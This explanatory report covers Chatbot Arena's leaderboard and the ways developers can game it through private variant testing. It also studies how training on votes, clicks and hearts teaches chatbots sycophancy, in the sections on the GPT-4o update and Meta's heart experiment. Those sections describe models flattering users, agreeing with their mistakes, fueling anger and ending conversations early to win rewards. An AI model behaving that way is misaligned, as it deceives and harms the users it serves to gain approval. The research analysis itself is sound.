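Hays and colleagues propose a rule meant to remove the advantage of entering copies of a model. Each developer would have to rank its own models in advance, and no model could score higher than one its developer had ranked above it. Cohere's higher-scoring copy would have kept its 1,069 only if Cohere had ranked it first; otherwise, Arena would have lowered its score to 1,052, the same as the other copy's. Since nobody can predict which copy will score higher, entering two would bring almost no advantage on average. The rule would not stop a developer from choosing the version that best suits voters' tastes.

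### The argument over the plot

Singh and colleagues also simulated how the best score rises with the number of variants, but their paper gives two incompatible results. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. More variants cannot produce a smaller gain in the same simulation, so one of the figures must be wrong or come from an earlier version.

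According to Arena, the original plot was unrelated to its site. The researchers had drawn random scores around an average of 1,200 and chosen the spread themselves, and the spread determined the result. The paper now describes generating battles and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to them, but the result still depends on the spread. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and chance accounts for only about 6 when each variant gets 3,000 votes. Most of the gain must therefore come from real differences between the variants, which the researchers assumed.

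Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants and found that luck alone gave a boost of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The rough method behind the table gives 14, so Arena's figure is believable. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that real differences between variants are not a problem, because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

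Arena is right about luck, but it understates the whole boost from private testing by calling it "minimal". A simulation with identical variants leaves out whatever a developer gains by finding the variant that voters prefer. Eleven points also matter in a ranking where 7 points separated first place from second in November 2026. At Arena's current minimum of 1,000 votes, luck would add about 25 points to the score of the best of 50 variants.

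### Unequal sampling and quiet removals

Singh and colleagues found that some models appeared in far more battles than others. One model from Google and one from OpenAI each took part in 34% of the sampled battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. These maximums probably exaggerate the gap. The sample averaged only about 65 battles a day, so luck usually inflates a model's highest daily share, and a company with many models has more chances of a high figure.

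The researchers' estimates of total battles are better evidence. OpenAI accounted for 20.4% and Google for 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% and that the researchers had left out models such as Llama. The two sides roughly agree, though, since the researchers' two groups of open models add up to 38.6%.

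Arena's weighting should keep frequently shown models from gaining points through their extra battles, and the extra votes make their scores depend less on luck. Their developers benefit mainly from the extra conversation data, which they can use for training.

Removing models affects the ranking more directly. Arena listed 47 of 243 public models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, including 80% of proprietary models and 88% or 89% of open ones. Arena's failure to list most of these models as retired is a stronger criticism than the difference between the two rates, which is fairly small.

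A retired model keeps the score it earned on the questions people were asking before its removal. Singh and colleagues showed how this can distort a ranking, using four imaginary models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When they removed the model that was weaker on the first task before the second task became common, the final order of all four models changed. They invented the win rates, so the example doesn't measure how much removals have distorted Arena's ranking.

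The effect appears moderate in real votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or leaving out one family of models could move other models up to four places in the ranking.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. The model that took second place on Arena was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a different version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release.

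Findeis and colleagues later gave the released version the same prompts that the experimental one had answered on Arena, and had an AI model compare each pair of answers. On their scale, 1 means that the experimental version showed a trait more strongly in every pair, and −1 means that the released version did. The experimental version scored 0.97 for length, 0.96 for bold and italics, 0.95 for enthusiasm and −0.37 for formal language.

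On the same scale, Arena voters' preference for longer answers was only 0.16 in a sample of 10,000 conversations from 2024. Voters chose the longer answer somewhat more often than chance, while the experimental Maverick wrote the longer answer almost every time. As long as longer answers keep winning battles, a developer seeking votes has no reason to stop at the length a typical voter likes, so a mild bias in voters can lead to an extremely wordy model.

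After users noticed the difference, Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles and added the public version to the site. Arena said that Meta should have made clear that the earlier version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the released Maverick ranked 32nd by 12 April, but cautioned that the gaps between many models were small. The difference in score may therefore have been smaller than a fall of 30 places suggests.

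The ranking was misleading because people who downloaded Maverick got a different version from the experimental one that voters had judged. Fresh votes would not have exposed this, because voters probably liked the experimental version as much as its score implied.

### The rules today

To address this problem, Arena's current policy allows a model to appear in the ranking before its general release only if the developer confirms in writing that it will release the identical model and publicly commits to doing so within two weeks. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can run a new test.

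The rules on luck are vaguer. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The current policy improves on this by covering every model with votes from before its release, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes and doesn't specify whether the old votes stay in the score. If they do, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 test votes would reduce 11 points of luck only to about 7.

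Singh and colleagues asked Arena to limit each developer to three variants at a time and to publish every variant's score. Arena adopted neither proposal. Developers may test as many variants as the system can handle, and they can withdraw an unreleased model before its test ends. But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or hide the score.

Arena requires only 20% of battles to be between two public models, so an unreleased model could appear in as many as 80%. Volunteers may therefore spend much of their time testing unreleased models for developers, although Arena doesn't publish the actual share.

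Two other changes make the site easier to check. Since June 2025 Arena has kept a public list of retired models, as it promised in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. The policy's April 2026 version let developers choose a system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers. The current version no longer mentions this but doesn't forbid it.

### Paid by the companies it ranks

The companies that Arena ranks also provide some of its income, since its *FAQ* lists "model labs" among the buyers of its evaluations.

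Some of Arena's investors have similar ties. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led its latest funding round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla in OpenAI.

Arena could help a customer without altering any votes, because it decides how many variants the system has room for, how often each model appears, when to retire a model, and when a preliminary score becomes final. A strict limit on private testing could annoy the companies that buy the most evaluations.

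There is no public evidence that Arena has made any of these decisions in return for money. The unequal testing that Singh and colleagues found dates from early 2025, months before Arena began selling evaluations, so those sales can't explain it. Arena also has a strong commercial reason to be fair, because developers would gain little from a high rank that everyone believed they had bought. But outsiders can't check how it treats paying customers without knowing who they are, how many variants each tested and how those variants scored.

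## What models learn from volunteers' feedback

A developer can use votes to choose among finished versions of a chatbot. It can also train the chatbot on votes, ratings and thumbs-up clicks, and the chatbot learns how to answer from this human feedback. Training can push a chatbot much further towards what voters like than choosing among a few versions can.

### From votes to rewards

This training usually has two steps, which Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*. The developer first fits a reward model, a program that scores an answer to a given question. The scores predict people's choices through the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena's ranking, with the scores of two answers in place of the strengths of two models. Arena estimates one number for each chatbot, but a reward model computes a score from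 the text of each answer, so it can score answers that nobody has voted on. It does this using whatever features the winning answers had in common, which may include correctness, length, headings or praise for the user.

In the second step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program also penalises large departures from the chatbot's original behaviour. In an idealised version of this process, each answer's new probability is proportional to

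old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. When β is zero, the chatbot doesn't change. As β rises, the highest-scoring answers increasingly replace the rest.

### How a small lean grows

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers flatter the user, and voters choose a flattering answer over an equally useful one without flattery 55% of the time. The reward model will score flattering answers higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The table shows how often the chatbot flatters after training when all votes are sincere and when 30% are cast at random.

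| Strength of training (β) | Flattering answers, no random votes | Flattering answers, 30% random votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 5 | 73% | 67% |
| 10 | 88% | 80% |
| 20 | 98% | 94% |

More votes would not reduce the 0.2, just as they would not reduce systematic error in the ranking. Random votes slow the growth of flattery but don't reverse it. They also slow gains in accuracy and every other feature that voters reward, so a developer may respond by training harder, which brings the flattery back. If voters had no preference for flattery, the expected difference in reward would be zero, and the share of flattering answers would stay near 50% however strong the training.

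*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about people who judge under the same conditions. If those conditions bias their choices in the same direction, a reward model will probably learn the bias, and a larger dataset won't reliably remove it. This would happen if bored voters all picked the more impressive-looking answer.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that training makes a chatbot agree more often with users' mistakes exactly when, among the answers it already gives, the agreeing ones have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than the others. (Sycophancy means excessive agreement or flattery.) The size of the change also depends on how often the chatbot agreed with mistakes before training, and if it almost never did, there is little for training to amplify.

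One study measured how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions with a user's wrong suggestion or objection added. For each question, the study generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The corrections scored higher on the rest, so training on these scores wouldn't make a chatbot agree with everything.

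The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on the questions where agreeing answers scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also judges the answers. Somebody who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may well vote for an answer that says so, while a different judge might know that it is wrong. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so the conjecture applies to its data, but nobody appears to have tested it.

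### What random votes leave behind

Reward models withstand a surprising amount of random error in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making 25% of the labels random lowered a reward model's accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 80.4%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared four sets of preference data and found that the set from LMSYS was one of the two that best withstood flipped labels.

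Measuring accuracy alone can miss some of the damage, though. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping the preferred and rejected labels in 10% of a dataset lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping one sixth of the labels for one reward model, and one third for another, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. A random vote matches the original label half the time, so these shares correspond to about one third and two thirds of votes being random.

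Random labeling errors may also bias a reward model toward longer answers. When the researchers swapped half the labels, which removes all information from them, the correlation between an answer's length and the reward model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A crowd that voted at random could therefore train a chatbot to be wordy, although real crowds are unlikely to be that careless.

### Training on Arena's conversations

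LMArena said in 2025 that it shared "a percentage of the collected data" with developers to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues report that a developer that runs its own model sees every question Arena sends to it, and that developers whose models run on another company's servers could request 20% of the data from their models' battles, including the votes.

The questions are valuable even without votes. In January, 7.3% of the questions that Cohere had received from Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word. Testing more private variants also brings in more questions. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

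To estimate how useful this data is, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. They kept the amount of training the same and changed only the share of examples that came from Arena battles. The other examples covered instruction following, maths, programming and various languages. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

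| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On Arena's scale, going from 23.5% to 49.9% would be a gain of about 200 points. That is far too large to be luck, but it may not carry over to the real ranking, because an AI model chose the winners. Training on any ordinary chatbot conversations might have produced some of the gain. Training a fourth copy on conversations from another site would have shown how much of the gain was specific to Arena.

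The MMLU scores suggest that the improvement didn't extend to general knowledge. They are only weak evidence that Arena data did harm, since the copy trained on the most Arena data scored higher than the copy trained on a moderate amount.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of biased votes, because Singh and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and did not fit a reward model. Nobody appears to have published a study that trains a chatbot on Arena's votes and then measures which of the voters' biases have grown.

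### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta came closest to such a test when it trained a chatbot on clicks from its own users. People using its Meta AI app can mark an answer with a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which would get a heart.

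They combined its score with helpfulness and safety scores from reward models trained on expert annotators' judgments. They then tried three versions of the chatbot on users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

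The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. To get them, the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes ended conversations that the user hadn't finished.

Training can exploit a harmless habit. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The reward model scored such messages highly, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye at the wrong time. In one case it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

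Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised the chatbot for properly refusing a request. They recommend using the reward model only alongside checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety. The version with the lower weight came close to a reasonable compromise, which suggests that users' clicks can be useful when they are given little weight.

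### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also tried to please them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

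OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

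Changing the weights can turn a penalty for flattery into a reward. In an invented example, the main signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer, while the signal from thumbs ratings adds 5. With weights of 90% and 10%, the answer loses 2.2 points overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it gains 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage flattery.

OpenAI also tried the update before release on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. Users' approval was part of both the training and the final check, so if users liked being flattered, the check was likely to miss the flattery that training had introduced.

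*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI was more cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that the clicks "likely" amplified the flattery. The company hasn't published a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the clicks caused. It has since promised to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when users' ratings are good.

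### Do people prefer flattery?

People often prefer flattery when discussing their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the others, people imagined being in a dispute where a Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one reply.

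Across the experiments, people rated the quality of the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher, trusted them more and were more willing to come back for advice. But people who had a real conversation with the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

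Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of these differences may come from disapproval rather than endorsement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeing one, well above the third expected by chance.

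A vote for the better answer doesn't show why the voter preferred it. People who picked the agreeing chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with the agreeing chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. This small difference could not have shown up in votes or clicks made right after an answer.

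People seem less keen on flattery addressed to somebody else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed human raters pairs of answers to 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy. One answer in each pair praised or agreed with the asker more. The raters chose that answer about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

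These raters hadn't written the questions, which fits the idea that people are most biased when they judge answers to their own questions. But Bharadwaj's team also used more obvious flattery, including compliments on an "insightful question", which may put people off. Arena's voters ask their own questions, so they may more closely resemble the people in Ibrahim's experiment. Many of them, though, ask about programming or facts, and those questions leave less room for flattery than questions about a quarrel with a friend.

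### Biases that nobody voted for

Training can also give a chatbot a habit that voters never liked. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model to mention the word "AI" more often in its better answers. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by how helpful and harmless they were. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time.

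Because the good answers contained the word "AI", the reward model learned to reward it anyway, giving the answer with the word a higher score in 77% of similar pairs. The share of answers containing the word rose from 19% before training to 100% afterwards. Human raters in a survey showed the same preference, choosing an answer with the word over one without it in 36% of pairs and doing the reverse in 1%.

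When Hahm and colleagues made the answers with and without the word equally good, the growth didn't occur. They had designed the original model to show the problem, so their figures don't indicate how often it happens by accident. But the cause is a basic limit of votes, which record which answer won but not why. More careful voters wouldn't solve this, because they would choose the better answers even more reliably.

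Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for this kind of growth in four existing reward models. In a sample of the models' training data, people had chosen the answer with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. To test the models, the researchers added jargon to answers while changing as little else as possible. The models' choices then disagreed with human raters' choices more than half the time, mostly because the models favoured jargon more than people did.

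Their figures for lists are weaker evidence, though they look more dramatic. In the training data, people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time, while the tested models chose it in 89.5% of rewritten pairs. But human raters who saw the same pairs mostly agreed with the models, so the higher figure may reflect the particular answers in the test as much as any growth in bias.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced these biases by adding training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Average disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The method requires somebody to identify the bias first, and Hahm's experiment shows that the bias could be toward anything, including a brand name.

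### Is lack of pay to blame?

Paid raters show some of these biases too. Anthropic paid crowd workers to chat with a model and choose between its replies, and released the results as a public dataset called HH-RLHF. Like Arena's voters, the workers were judging replies to their own messages. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed the data in 2024 and found that workers tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness.

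Paid judgments can also be very noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that 39% of preferences in HH-RLHF are noisy. That figure probably includes honest disagreement as well as carelessness.

Volunteers can do much more structured work than Arena asks of them. In OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged conversations. The dataset that Andreas Köpf and colleagues released in 2023 contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers followed written guidelines and often ranked replies to questions that other people had asked. Ranking replies to other people's questions reduced the risk that volunteers would favor replies that agreed with their own mistakes, but the volunteers were not representative of the public. In a survey of contributors, 89% were men, and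 the median age was 26.

| Source of feedback | Paid? | Whose questions people judge | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | No | Their own | Very little |
| OpenAssistant rankings | No | Often other people's | Written guidelines |
| Thumbs and hearts in a product | No | Their own | None |
| Paid annotation | Yes | Their own or assigned ones | Usually detailed instructions |

Feedback clicks in a product have the most obvious selection problem, because people react to so few messages. At Meta, heart reactions were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A thumbs-down also depends on what the user expects, so its meaning can change as people's standards rise.

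A developer has more control over annotators it pays, since it can choose them, assign them questions they didn't write and require them to check facts. Those measures could make a chatbot less likely to agree with users' mistakes, but payment alone doesn't. Nobody appears to have trained copies of the same chatbot separately on volunteers' votes, users' clicks and paid judgments of the same answers, so a chatbot's flattery is weak evidence that its developer relied on unpaid voters.

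## What survey methods can repair

Survey researchers have long had to deal with careless and self-selected respondents, and Arena could borrow many of their remedies. Some change how a site collects votes, and others correct the votes afterwards. Several reduce one error but may add another.

### Why people settle for a quick answer

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed a theory of why people answer surveys badly. To answer well, people have to understand the question, search their memory, form a judgment and choose the option that matches it. People satisfice when they do this carelessly, or when they skip the searching and judging and pick the first option that seems acceptable. Krosnick argued that satisficing is more common when the task is hard and when people have little ability or motivation to do it.

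Comparing two long programs can be hard, and voters may lack the ability or interest to do it well. A site can't easily change its visitors, but it can make the task easier. Arena's web-development contests, for example, let voters try the finished pages instead of reading the code. For written answers, a site could highlight the sentences on which the two models disagree. That would draw attention to possible errors, but it would also steer voters towards whatever the site chose.

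### Asking voters why they came

Jun and colleagues recommend asking participants about their motives and using the replies to interpret careless-looking data. Arena could put the five LabintheWild questions to a random 1% of visitors before their first battle. It could then compare the rankings produced by bored and interested visitors, although the votes themselves would be no better. If the bored group favoured longer answers, Arena could estimate how much that preference affects the published ranking. The questions would take a few seconds, though bored people may be the most likely to skip them.

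A site can also address self-selection by varying its invitation. Jun and colleagues suggest rotating the slogans that advertise an experiment, because different slogans on LabintheWild attracted people with different motives. However, each slogan advertised a different experiment, so the task may have attracted people more than the wording did.

Arena could separate the two by advertising on other websites, with some ads offering the newest models and others asking for help measuring AI. Everyone would arrive at the same site, so any difference between the groups' votes would come from whom each ad attracted. Varied invitations would bring in a wider mix of people, but not necessarily a representative one.

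### Attention checks

Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, used two kinds of attention check. For one, they told people to answer "2" to a question, add 3 and give the result as their next answer. For the other, they hid an item in a long questionnaire stating that the respondent was not paying attention, and only people who strongly disagreed passed.

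On Arena, the equivalent might be a battle in which one answer responds to a completely different question. Anyone who votes for that answer probably hasn't read it, whatever their taste in chatbots. But visitors come for useful answers, so Arena would drive them away if it did this often.

The usual next step is to drop everyone who fails, which changes the makeup of the sample. After adjusting for motive, Jun and colleagues found that women had about half the odds of failing that men had. Each extra year of age lowered the odds by 3%, so a 60-year-old had about 40% of the odds of a 30-year-old. In a group that is half women and has LabintheWild's pass rate of 7.6%, dropping those who fail would remove more than nine in ten participants and leave a group that is about 65% women.

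This does harm only if men and women prefer different models, in which case the site has replaced random error with systematic error. A check that almost everybody passes would distort the sample much less, so the LabintheWild figures are a worst case.

### Asking the same question twice

A site can measure carelessness without excluding anybody. Arena could show a few voters the same two answers again later in their session, with left and right swapped, and count how often the second vote matches the first.

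Suppose a share *r* of votes is random, careful voters always repeat their choice and every vote picks a winner. Both votes are careful with probability (1 − *r*)², and then they match. Otherwise they match half the time, so

share of repeats that match = ½ + ½(1 − *r*)²

If 10% of votes are random, 90.5% of the repeats will match, and if 30% are random, 74.5% will. One repeat from each of 1,000 voters would measure this share to within two or three percentage points. That solves a problem with judging voters individually, which is that most people vote too few times. Arena could then undo the shrinkage in a recorded win rate:

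corrected win rate = (recorded win rate − *r*/2) / (1 − *r*)

If 10% of votes are random, correcting for them raises a recorded win rate of 62.6% to 64.0%. Since people are probably more careless on hard questions, Arena would need to estimate *r*, the share of random votes, separately for each kind of question.

Repeated votes can lead to an estimate of carelessness that is too low or too high. People who remember their first vote will repeat it, which hides carelessness, while careful people may change their minds about two equally good answers. Repeats also can't detect a consistent bad habit, such as always picking the longer answer, because the two votes will match perfectly.

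Questions with known answers can help detect that habit. Jung and colleagues identified 2,143 maths battles in Arena's data in which two AI models agreed on whether each answer was right. In 23% of them, only one answer was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. The other voters may have been careless, or may have checked the calculation and got it wrong. A site that used such battles to screen voters would remove some careful people who are bad at maths.

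### Reasons and separate ratings

Zhao and colleagues, who simulated random voting, suggest asking people to explain their votes, but they did not test this on Arena. Having to give a reason might make careless visitors think again or leave without voting, and it would give the site some evidence of whether they had read the answers. Typing takes much longer than clicking, so the site would probably lose votes, especially from people who find writing difficult. Anyone determined to cheat could also have a chatbot write the reasons.

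Separate ratings address a different problem, which is that a single vote combines everything a person liked. When Petrova and colleagues collected separate ratings for HUMAINE, Magistral Medium came second for the flow of the conversation but twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. A developer can learn much more from those two results than from one overall rank.

The ratings also suggest that people find communication style easier to compare than reasoning and task performance. In every age group, between 17% and 20% of comparisons on style ended in a tie. For reasoning and task performance, ties rose from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest. If so, style may influence an overall vote more than people intend.

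But people who like an answer tend to rate all its qualities highly, even when asked about each one separately. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Clearer questions also don't guarantee agreement, since the four students whom Zhao and colleagues recruited rated several qualities one by one and still disagreed.

### What a paid panel costs

A site that recruits a panel can choose who judges, set quotas for age or occupation, and know who everyone is. In 2020, Peer and colleagues compared five sources of American participants on attention, understanding of instructions, honesty and consistency. Without screening, only Prolific did well on all four. With screening, CloudResearch did well too, but Mechanical Turk still gave poor results. Three of the five researchers worked for Prolific, so independent replication would be valuable, although the team registered its plans in advance and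 published its data.

High approval ratings from earlier jobs didn't predict good data. On Mechanical Turk, the worst data came from people who called the site their main source of income but spent few hours a week on it. A site that hires evaluators therefore has to test them itself instead of relying on their approval ratings.

The choice of panel can also change the sample. The researchers asked Prolific and the survey company Qualtrics for 500 adults each in the United States and set no other quotas. The average age was 31.5 for Prolific's participants and 60.4 for Qualtrics's. The survey took 13 minutes on average, and the 500 participants cost about $1,250 from Prolific and $2,300 from Qualtrics.

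HUMAINE paid about £2.25 per comparison. At that rate, giving each of Arena's 427 text models the minimum of 1,000 votes would take 213,500 comparisons and cost about £480,000 in pay. That is less than 1% of Arena's annualised revenue, but the resulting intervals would be about ±22 points, too wide to separate the leading models. Matching Arena's 9.2 million votes would cost more than £20 million.

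Arena could instead use a small panel to check the volunteers' votes. It could ask 10,000 panel members to compare one pair of closely ranked models on questions of their own, for about £22,500. The panel's win rate would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, which would be small enough to reveal the 2.5-point error from self-selection in the earlier invented example. Panel members are self-selected too, so they would be an imperfect reference, though a better one than Arena's visitors.

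### SciArena's researchers

Some questions are better judged by experts than by a cross-section of the public. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhao who simulated random voting) describes a version of Arena for questions about scientific papers. The site finds 30 relevant passages, gives the same ones to two unnamed models, and asks the person who posed the question to choose the better answer.

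The team began with 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers, and gave them an hour of training. To check their votes, it had a second expert from a closely related field judge 400 of the same comparisons. The two experts agreed 82% of the time. Two people choosing at random, but picking each option as often as voters across the site did, would agree about 40% of the time. The 82% agreement is therefore much stronger evidence of shared judgment than the checks of Arena's votes provided.

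When voters judged some comparisons again after at least two weeks, they matched their earlier votes 94% of the time. They disagreed with each other about three times as often as with themselves. Most of the disagreement between experts seems to come from lasting differences in knowledge or taste, and more careful reading wouldn't remove it.

After SciArena opened to the public, its team reviewed 133 votes from the new users and judged 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. With so few votes, the true share of wrong ones could be about 5% to 15%. The reviewers may have been lenient, because they were assessing votes on their own site and could see how each person had voted.

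A typical difference in length was worth about 24 points on SciArena, compared with 43 in Arena's 2024 analysis. SciArena's voters also rewarded citations that supported the text and penalised those that didn't, whereas Search Arena's voters rewarded both kinds almost equally. Expertise may explain these differences, but SciArena had also removed headings, lists and bold text, and given both models the same sources. Nobody has shown the same answers to trained and untrained voters, so the effect of the training is unknown.

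Experts are also scarce. The site collected 20,832 votes on 47 models in its first eight months. OpenAI's o3 ranked first, 25 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, which had appeared in only 341 battles. The rough method used for Arena's scores gives a margin of about ±37 points for that many votes, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

### Reweighting the votes

Post-stratification corrects a sample after collection by weighting each group according to its share of the population. Suppose young and old voters choose between model A and model B.

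| Group | A's win rate | Share of voters | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Old | 44% | 30% | 70% |

If every vote counts equally, A wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 44% = 55.2% and leads by 36 rating points. If the same votes are weighted by population shares, A wins 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 44% = 48.8% and trails by 8 points.

The correction makes the result less precise, because each older person's vote now counts more than five times as much as a younger person's. Ten thousand votes weighted this way are about as informative as 5,700 unweighted ones, so the margin of error grows by a third.

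Post-stratification also assumes that the older people who vote resemble the older people who don't. A 60-year-old who visits Arena to test new models may have more in common with a 25-year-old enthusiast than with other 60-year-olds. If A would win 52% of votes from all older people, not the 44% it gets from those on the site, its true win rate in the population is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 52% = 54.4%. The uncorrected figure of 55.2% was within a point of this, but the correction lowered it to 48.8%, more than five points too low.

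Weighting voters by a trait closer to the cause of the bias would work better. If enthusiasm is what separates voters from the public, Arena should ask voters how often they use chatbots and whether AI is part of their job. It would then need answers to the same questions from a representative survey of the public. Arena already records the language of each prompt and could reweight by language without asking any questions, but language is a weak indicator of enthusiasm.

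### Small groups

Weighting by several traits at once quickly produces tiny groups. HUMAINE's categories of age, ethnicity and politics create 36 combinations in the United States and 60 in Britain. A combination with only a few voters gives an unreliable win rate, and a large weight would magnify its error.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, which Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little introduced in 1997, deals with this by letting small groups borrow information from the rest. In a simplified version, the estimate for a group is

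estimate = *w* × group's win rate + (1 − *w*) × overall win rate

*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

Here *n* is the group's number of votes, σ²/*n* is the random variation in its win rate, and τ is how much groups typically differ. A large group's estimate stays close to its own win rate, while a small group's moves most of the way to the average.

Suppose A wins 55% of votes overall, groups typically differ from that figure by 5 percentage points, and A wins 72% in one group. The estimate for that group is 58.4% if it cast 25 votes (*w* = 0.2) and 68.6% if it cast 400 (*w* = 0.8). The final step is to weight each group's estimate by the group's share of the population.

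HUMAINE's method similarly starts with a model's overall strength and adds an adjustment for each voter's age, ethnicity and politics. This avoids estimating every combination of these traits separately, but it would miss a preference that young conservatives have but young people and conservatives in general don't.

The best-known test of the approach used a sample that may be even more lopsided than Arena's. Before the 2012 American presidential election, Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman polled about 346,000 Xbox users. Men made up 93% of them, compared with 47% of the electorate. After the adjustment, the estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts.

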